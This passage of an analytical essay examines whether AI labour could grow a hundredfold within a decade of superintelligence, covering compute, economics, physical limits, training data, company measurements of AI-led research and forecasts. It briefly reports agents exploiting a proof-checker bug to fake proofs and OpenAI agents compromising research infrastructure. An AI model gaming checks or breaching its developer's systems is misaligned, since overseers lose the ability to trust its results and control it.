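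| Yearly growth in computing power | Growth over ten years | Software gain needed for 100 times as many AI workers | Software gain needed for the world total to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-fold | 100-fold | 40,000-fold (2.9-fold a year) |
| 1.3-fold | 14-fold | 7-fold | 2,900-fold (2.2-fold a year) |
| 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 1.7-fold | 690-fold (1.9-fold a year) |
| 2-fold | 1,024-fold | none | 39-fold (1.4-fold a year) |
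| 3.3-fold (the trend since 2022) | 145,000-fold | none | none |

If computing power grows 1.3-fold a year, the world total reaches the threshold with Tadepalli's estimate that software improves 2.5-fold a year, but not with Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold. Doubling computing power every year would be enough with either estimate.

Computing power can grow quickly even if spending stops rising. When the stock of computing power doubles every seven months, about 70% of it is less than a year old. If companies kept spending as much on chips as they did last year, and each year's chips offered 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar as the last, the total stock would grow 100- to 120-fold in ten years, depending on how soon the companies retired old chips. A levelling off of investment would therefore not prevent a hundredfold increase in AI workers, though a collapse might.

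Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for the cost of a fixed piece of AI work. They assume that better chips and algorithms together reduce the cost fourfold each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have recently fallen faster. An analysis by Emberson and Roodman, which they cite, found that prices fell an average of 13-fold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

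The number of AI workers could also grow more slowly because the most useful work might require newer models that cost much more to run, especially where AI systems compete. In cyber-defence, for instance, cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use more of it. Companies could also use much of their new computing power for AI research or simulations instead of running more workers.

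Chips need electricity, so if the supply to data centres stopped growing, computing power could increase only as fast as chips became more energy-efficient. Processors also spend time waiting for data. As models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of connected chips, can take longer than the calculations themselves. A hundredfold increase in the operations that chips can perform may therefore allow much less than a hundredfold increase in useful work.

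A decade also gives governments and the public time to react. Genewein and colleagues think that a large accident or a credible near miss could make further growth politically impossible even if it were still technically feasible. Economic and military competition would encourage growth. A chip shortage or a political decision to restrict growth seems more likely than any law of physics to keep it below the hundredfold threshold.

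### When AI helps pay for more AI

Whether investment can continue depends partly on how much AI adds to the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this link. Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Adding AI workers then raises output directly, because they help produce goods and services, and indirectly, because they help discover better technology. The economy can invest some of the extra output in computing power to run more AI workers and train better models.

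In this model, growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This depends on only three things: labour's current share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Estimates based on past research put the automation threshold at a surprisingly low 13% of tasks, if every sector automates the same share.

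A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose that spending is constant and that AI labour depends only on the efficiency of software and the quality of chips. Let *a* be the share of research tasks that AI does, *s* the returns to research effort in software and *h* the returns in hardware. If AI labour rises by 1%, research effort rises by about *a*%. Software then improves by *as*% and chips by *ah*%, so AI labour eventually rises by a further *a*(*s* + *h*)%. The loop strengthens itself if:

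*a*(*s* + *h*) > 1

If *h* is 5, the historical figure for chips, and *s* is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's estimate for software, *a* has to exceed 16%. Lowering *s* to 0.46, to allow for a shortage of computing power for experiments, raises this threshold only to 18%, so the disputed returns to software matter much less once chip research is part of the loop. In the full model, which also includes the loop through output and investment, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

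Growth can be slow even if the threshold for explosive growth is low. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, but an economy growing at 6% a year instead of 3% would grow by only about 80% in a decade. Just above the threshold, output in the model might take many decades to reach infinity. The six-year path to a singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that AI does all software research.

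Since Pour's superintelligence outperforms people at most or all useful tasks, it could presumably automate far more than 13% of them. The bigger problem is that the 13% figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between AI and human work, so it leaves out the bottlenecks that tasks still done by people could cause. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important, although fast enough automation can make up for them.

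### Physics and energy

The laws of physics limit computation. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and a given space can hold only a limited amount of information. The best-known limit on energy use is Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information requires at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

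Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chip technology could improve about a millionfold before approaching that limit, and that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. The number of chips could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold if people captured all the energy the sun emits. Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth beyond the solar system would be slow, however intelligent the AI.

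Pour's threshold requires less than a 100,000-fold increase in AI labour, even with everyone in the world counted. Better chips and more chips could together provide a 100-billion-fold increase before reaching physical limits. Physics is therefore very unlikely to prevent a hundredfold rise in cumulative intelligence, although the time needed to build things could prevent it.

### Today's chips and algorithms

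Ord distinguishes the limits of physics from the limits of a particular technology. Even the best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that the current type of chip could improve about a hundredfold. If chips improved 1.5-fold a year, they would be 58 times better after a decade and approaching that limit. They could reach it sooner if AI accelerated chip research.

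At this ceiling, a hundredfold improvement in chips would allow 100 times as many AI workers, only a small part of the 40,000-fold increase needed if everyone is counted. The rest would have to come from better software, more factories or a new kind of chip.

The best possible neural network could be far less intelligent than the best possible algorithm running on the same computers. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI systems trained on human writing can combine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model could work its way to general relativity if the only science in its training data came from before Newton, since it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism.

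If they are right, AI would have to develop new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, and intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science. The thought experiment is persuasive about how much models inherit from people. But human society developed its concepts this way over centuries, so the thought experiment doesn't show that a large population of AI researchers could never do the same.

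Some evidence suggests that better learning algorithms are possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that training the first AI to match top human experts would take 10²⁹ operations. Human learning takes about 10²⁴, so the brain would be roughly 100,000 times as efficient. They guess that software could improve another ten-million-fold beyond the brain, with very wide uncertainty. Even if running efficiency rose only with the square root of training efficiency, the combined 10¹²-fold gain would make AI a million times more efficient to run.

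It is harder to say how much of this room will remain when superintelligence arrives, because AI might have to use up some of it to become superintelligent. The limits of current algorithms could then prevent individual systems from becoming much more intelligent. Those limits would be less of an obstacle to running more copies, and more copies would be enough for a hundredfold increase if intelligence is counted as labour.

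### Problems that more intelligence cannot solve

Some tasks remain impossible however intelligent an AI system is. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Perfect play in chess would require a search too large for any realistic computer. Ord notes that an optimal reasoner could still lose a game stacked against it.

Genewein and colleagues explain that limits like these are often less restrictive than they sound. Chess programs play far better than any human without searching every possibility, because good approximations are enough. We can infer little from theory about which other hard problems have approximations this good, so we cannot use it to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

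In chaotic systems, a hundredfold improvement can bring only a small gain. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 100 times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 13 days, because 100 is about 6.6 doublings. Having 100 times as many AI systems study the same measurements would not make the weather much more predictable.

These limits could keep a hundredfold increase in AI labour from producing a hundredfold increase in results, particularly in fields that depend on predicting complicated systems or waiting for living things to grow. They do not prevent the increase in labour itself, because they do not restrict how many AI workers a company can run.

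### Will training data run out?

A common rule for getting the most from a training budget is to increase model size and training data in the same proportion. Under this rule, a training run with 100 times as much computing power needs about ten times as much data. People do not write new text nearly fast enough to keep up, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Chan and colleagues say that limits on data growth may slow software progress.

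Using AI to write more text is not a simple solution to a shortage of training data, because when researchers repeatedly trained models on their own unselected output, the models stopped improving or got worse. A better method is to have a model use extra computing power to find good answers, then train the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go this way. It searched for strong moves, learned to predict the results, and used its improved predictions to search more efficiently.

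AI systems can also learn from simulations and from their interactions with users. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data is more likely to slow progress than stop it, because companies can increasingly turn computing power into data. Ord is less optimistic about knowledge that people rarely write down, such as physical skills or the context of a particular job. A very intelligent system could still be poor at these if it had no way to practise them.

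Copying a trained model requires no new data, so a data shortage would not directly reduce the number of AI workers. The shortage would matter much more if a hundredfold increase in intelligence depended on better models.

### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

AlphaZero's method works because the rules of a game determine who has won. Much recent progress in language models has come from a similar approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the successful ones. This approach suits mathematics and programming well. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in a language that lets a computer check every step.

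It is much harder to check automatically whether a business strategy is wise or a research question is worth asking. If AI progressed slowly at such tasks, its effects could arrive slowly too. Genewein and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's (2025) view that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", whose effects would be profound but no larger than the internet's, and gradual enough for societies to adapt.

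Ord thinks AI performance on tasks without verifiable rewards may plateau even with effectively unlimited computing power. AI efficiency could then go to infinity in a mathematical model while actual AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

One reply is that AI research is largely checkable. If a new algorithm trains a model to the same test score with half the computation, a company can measure the saving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI companies to automate software research before chip research, partly because software experiments can run on a computer, while many hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. AI companies can also generate the data they need from their own work.

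According to the newsletter *Five Hours To Decide Everything*, research takes taste in deciding what to try, and nobody has managed to write that taste down as a set of rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects to build "a whole research lab in a data center". The newsletter presents a July 2026 experiment by a Princeton team, led by Kapoor and Peter Kirgis, as a sign of how far AI still is from that goal. Situational Intelligence's *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) calls the evidence on open-ended research thin, because tests with narrow, verifiable tasks leave it out. This is a reason to be uncertain whether AI can do such research, but it doesn't show that AI can't.

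Automatic checks can also fail when AI systems try very hard to satisfy them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott. This kind of cheating could happen more easily when the goal is general intelligence, because the standard of success is less clear than in mathematics. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general intelligence that works far above the human level.

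How much this matters for the hundredfold threshold depends on whether the increase comes from having more AI workers or better ones. Making an existing model cheaper to run is one of the easiest goals in AI research to check, because a company can compare the new version's answers and costs with the old one's. Growth in the number of AI workers therefore depends relatively little on progress in open-ended tasks. Making each worker wiser or more original is much harder to check, so a hundredfold increase that relied on it would be less certain.

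## What research at Anthropic and OpenAI shows so far

Researchers can now measure some parts of the feedback loop that are assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of their own research AI does. In November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. All these figures cover short periods, and most of the underlying data come from the companies.

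### How much of Anthropic's research does AI lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how far Claude, its AI model, has automated the company's research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each category from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own).

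At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. In August 2026, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and about 26% of the work had reached AL4. No category had reached AL5.

Sources differ slightly on the starting point. IT之家 reports that AI led less than 1% of the work in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. The rise was steep either way, but Tadepalli's capability return is about 0.95 if the rise took five months, starting in March, and about 0.8 if it took six.

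The index depends on one Claude model's judgement of another's work. It is also a poor measure of speed, because AI could lead a task without finishing it sooner than a person would.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer there adds per day.

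Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which many people expect to be hard to automate. It took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is some of the best evidence that AI is improving at more than writing code. However, people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the result may not hold for ordinary decisions. Choosing a next step is also easier than choosing a research programme.

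### More agents than people at OpenAI

Before June 2026, the coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than the people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In November the ratio was 5.7, which implies that it was doubling about every three and a half months. If that continued, it would grow a hundredfold in less than two years.

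Pour's claim requires this kind of growth if intelligence is counted as labour, but the hours include failed attempts and duplicated work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention at least once.

OpenAI also found that researchers' use of the agents increased in every category of research work between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Several teams that held regular office hours to help researchers fix their experiments noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

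The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. This is consistent with agents speeding up research, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which may explain part of the increase. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects overall progress to rise less than these measurements do.

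### Why more automation does not mean equally faster progress

AI makes code easier to write, so people use it to write code that would not otherwise have been worth writing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would become less than twice as productive. They would become ten times as productive if the remaining 10% were the only part that took time.

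The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 26%. If this is a share of research time, then even if AI-led tasks took no time at all, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from work that people still lead with AI's help.

Workers also find it hard to judge their own productivity. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the figure. They also cite a survey of technical workers elsewhere, who estimated gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and an influential 2025 study which found that AI made experienced software developers less productive.

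Even a true fourfold gain in productivity would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of the gain needed to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research thinks people working about five times as fast would be enough, and that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would imply about eight times as fast.

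If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, these views have the following implications:

| Source of the estimate | Productivity needed to double the pace of progress | Pace of progress if productivity rises fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8-fold | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | about 40-fold | 1.3 times |

The views differ by a factor of eight on how much productivity is needed, but by much less on the effect of a fourfold gain. Finding out which view is closest to correct requires measuring progress directly.

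### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

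METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

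*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, its help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to what Redwood Research's estimate implies for a fourfold gain in productivity, and well above what Anthropic's implies.

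METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments is already holding Anthropic back. But the public cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

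Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. The missing evidence might strengthen the case for acceleration, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### How solid is the doubling?

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, rather than 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain this, METR suggests that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

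The estimated speedup also depends heavily on when the faster period is taken to begin. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives two of Anthropic's earlier calculations. If the faster period starts with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure is so high because it covers only two months, in which the score rose by about eight points. One unusually good model can look like a new trend over such a short period.

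Data from Anthropic's recent internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from public models alone, but adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before, without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A doubling therefore does not require a feedback loop, and METR's attribution of 80% to AI matters more than the doubling itself. The recent pace is also more impressive because METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and already includes nearly all of the earlier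 acceleration.

Anthropic's assessment is close to METR's. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of that document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

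This factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as a threshold. Progress crosses it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might do so imminently. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

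### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of progress without causing an explosion, because the faster progress might still depend on more staff and more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which is a much stronger condition than Pour's.

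Their test for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research corresponds to Eth and Davidson's *r*. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about threefold a year, so the return is 1. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

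Doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, which makes the next model 4.5 points better. The acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with their estimate that each point has raised research effort by 9% so far.

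The gap is larger than these percentages suggest, because gains compound. A gain of 15% per point would have raised research effort about tenfold over the 16 points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from the Claude model of February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which is only part of research effort. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, total effort would have risen about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

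METR's assessment leads to a similar number. If AI's help makes progress 1.7 times as fast and progress is proportional to research effort, AI has raised effort by about 70%. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a little over 3% per point. The measured doubling is therefore compatible with a feedback loop much too weak to sustain itself. But the 3% is an average, and most of the gain probably came from the latest models, so the next point could raise effort by much more.

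The threshold is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research roughly doubles and each point has to add only about 7%. But research effort may have grown more than threefold as OpenAI and others gave their agents more computing power, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain per point, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies. Older studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15% per point, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. No company has published this share, so outsiders cannot tell how close companies are to that level.

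### Naam's doubts about a million agents

We can use the figures from OpenAI and METR to roughly test Ramez Naam's doubts about huge numbers of parallel agents, if we assume that Anthropic uses about as many agents as OpenAI and treat an agent's workday as equal to a person's.

At 5.7 agent workdays for each human one, total research labour is 6.7 times what people supply alone. If this has doubled the pace of progress, the returns to extra labour are already diminishing steeply, as Naam would expect. What happens with far more agents depends on the shape of the curve:

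| Research labour, compared with people alone | Pace if it rises with a fixed power of labour | Pace if it rises with the logarithm of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 5 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 million times | about 150 times | 8 times |

The two curves give the same estimate for today, but their estimates for a million times as much labour differ almost 20-fold. Naam could be right that a million agents would achieve surprisingly little, and no measurement so far contradicts him. However, even the pessimistic curve may allow a hundredfold improvement. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and constant effort yields constant absolute gains, research has to be 3.7 times as fast to improve software a hundredfold within ten years. On the logarithmic curve, that takes about 170 times as much labour as people supply alone.

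This calculation relies on a single comparison between two companies and attributes all of the acceleration to more labour, though some of it must have come from better agents. That supports the reply that automation improves the quality of research as well as its quantity, but it also means adding more copies of the same agents would help less than the table suggests.

Naam has also questioned how impressive the recent models are. He argues that Mythos Preview stands out less on public index scores than on Anthropic's. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses this claim and expresses some doubt about his analysis. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic's include internal benchmarks. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives his objection some support, but METR's evidence from unreleased models, which appeared after his essay, counts against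 it.

Agents may also find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the best arguments against acceleration. According to the system cards they cite, AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but often fail at complex debugging. This makes them better suited to research that advances through many small, measurable gains than to research that depends on understanding why something unexpected happened.

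Progress could also accelerate in AI research while remaining slower elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

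If this gap persisted, AI labour could grow a hundredfold in mathematics and programming while adding much less to the world's total intelligence. The gap might close once superintelligence arrives, because Pour's definition requires AI to exceed people at most or all useful tasks. Measurement is likely to get harder before then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

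### What twice the pace would mean over ten years

Suppose that software would have made AI 2.5 times as efficient each year at the old pace, as Tadepalli estimates, and that progress now continues at a multiple of that pace without accelerating further. With a fixed stock of chips and 20 million AI workers at the start, the world would reach the hundredfold threshold after the following times:

| Pace compared with before | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years, counting everyone | Years, counting only researchers |
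|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 2.5-fold | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| 1.1 (METR's lowest estimate) | 2.7-fold | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 3.6-fold | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 5.7-fold | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.9 (METR's highest estimate) | 14-fold | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The threshold would be reached in time without the speed-up if only researchers count. If everyone counts, it would be missed without the speed-up but passed with almost four years to spare with it, and no further acceleration would be needed. This supports Pour's claim more strongly than it supports an explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, because a steady doubling of the pace would not cause one.

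The table assumes that running AI becomes cheaper as quickly as AI gets better at well-specified tasks. METR measured only the improvement at tasks, and Anthropic's supply of chips was growing at the time. With a fixed supply, AI might not have improved as quickly.

The assumption that the pace lasts is weaker still, because METR compared about one year with the year and a half before it. If software improved 5.7-fold a year for two years and then stopped, it would be only about 32 times as efficient. Chips would have to provide the rest, with computing power growing about 17% a year for ten years if only researchers count, which seems easy, or doubling every year if everyone counts.

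The ten years in Pour's claim also begin only once superintelligence exists. AI would then do far more of the research than the 26% it led at Anthropic in August, which should make progress faster than METR measured. But researchers would have made more of the easy discoveries by then, and measurements from 2026 cannot show which effect would be larger.

Companies and governments could also decide to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted one class of models further, and the computing power used to train that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that increased training of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one kind of model may therefore redirect research more than reduce it, and slowing the growth of total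 intelligence for years would probably require broader limits.

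## What forecasters have predicted and how they reasoned

Pour published a table of forecasts with his June 2023 podcast episode. He gave a 10% chance of a hundredfold intelligence explosion by 2063 and a 50% chance by 2098. He gave no date for a 90% chance because he thought there was at least a 10% chance that such an explosion is impossible.

| Stage | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
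| AGI | 2043 | 2068 |
| Superintelligence | 2053 | 2088 |
| Hundredfold explosion | 2063 | 2098 |

The 2068 date is based on "biological anchors", a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI needs. Pour allowed 25 years for hardware to reach that level, ten for AI to learn by trial and error and gather other data, and ten for it to match people at physical and other remaining tasks. The 2043 date is based on Cotra's estimates being too high. AI could then match people at cognitive tasks by 2033 on roughly today's hardware, though at a high cost per hour, and could match them at everything else ten years later.

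Pour expected superintelligence 10 to 30 years after AGI, with a longer gap if AGI arrives late, since that would suggest that general intelligence is a hard problem. If superintelligence exists and nothing strongly limits its further growth, he thought a hundredfold intelligence explosion was highly likely within about ten years.

Pour and his guest, Hunter Jay, disagreed about when AGI will arrive. They debated how much hardware it needs and how much of its learning has to happen in sequence. The answers affect when AGI arrives but not what would follow superintelligence.

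Adding ten years to each date slightly overstates the chance of an explosion. If an explosion follows superintelligence within ten years 90% of the time, a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2088 gives about a 45% chance of an explosion by 2098.

### Building a forecast from conditional probabilities

A forecaster can make each step explicit by giving its probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are purely illustrative:

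| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists by 2040 | 60% |
| If so, companies and governments let AI keep growing for ten years | 75% |
| If so, no ceiling keeps the growth below a hundredfold | 90% |
| If so, growth is fast enough to get there within ten years | 70% |

The last three steps multiply to 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47, so this forecaster gives Pour's claim a 47% chance. Including the first step gives a 28% chance of an explosion by 2050. Someone who put only a 10% chance on superintelligence by 2040 but agreed about everything else would put the chance of an explosion by 2050 at about 5%. That person would still give Pour's claim a 47% chance, because the two forecasters disagree only about the first step.

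Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps goes wrong if the forecaster estimates each one without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if superintelligence exists by 2040, AI research has presumably gone well, so fast growth is more likely than it seems today.

### Surveys and tournaments up to 2025

Three earlier exercises asked about something like an intelligence explosion. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. In 2025, METR and the institute ran a pilot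 with 18 people.

| Exercise | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Once AI does nearly all research and development, could technological progress become over ten times faster in less than five years? | 41–60% likely that this argument is broadly correct |
| Tournament, 2022 | Will the world economy, in any year up to 2100, be more than 15% larger than its previous record? | Superforecasters 2.75%, experts 19% |
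| Pilot, 2025 | Before 2029, will effective compute grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018? | Superforecasters 8%, experts 20% |

Answers varied widely around the survey's median. In the first survey in the series, which had the same median, 29% of researchers thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

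Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely technological progress was to increase dramatically once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within 30 years. The survey had no ten-year question, but simple curves through these two answers give a chance of roughly 50% within ten years.

The tournament's participants were much more doubtful, partly because their question did not assume that advanced AI would exist. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, and a 3.8% chance of 15% growth by then. Assuming that such growth requires such AI, these forecasts imply about a 29% chance of the growth if the AI exists by then. The figures for all experts were 25% and 16%, which imply a chance of about 64%.

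These ratios are rough because they treat a group's medians as one person's beliefs. The forecasts were also sometimes inconsistent. In the same follow-up, superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, although the chance can't fall when the deadline is later. The experts made the same mistake.

In the pilot, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, while the experts' stayed at about 20%. Success at day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

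### How the earlier forecasts have fared

Some of the survey's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, though the three questions above remain open. In 2023, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI solved one in 2026 after 88 hours of work, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The researchers also expected AI to take 22 years to produce theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, and it has now produced hundreds of important results.

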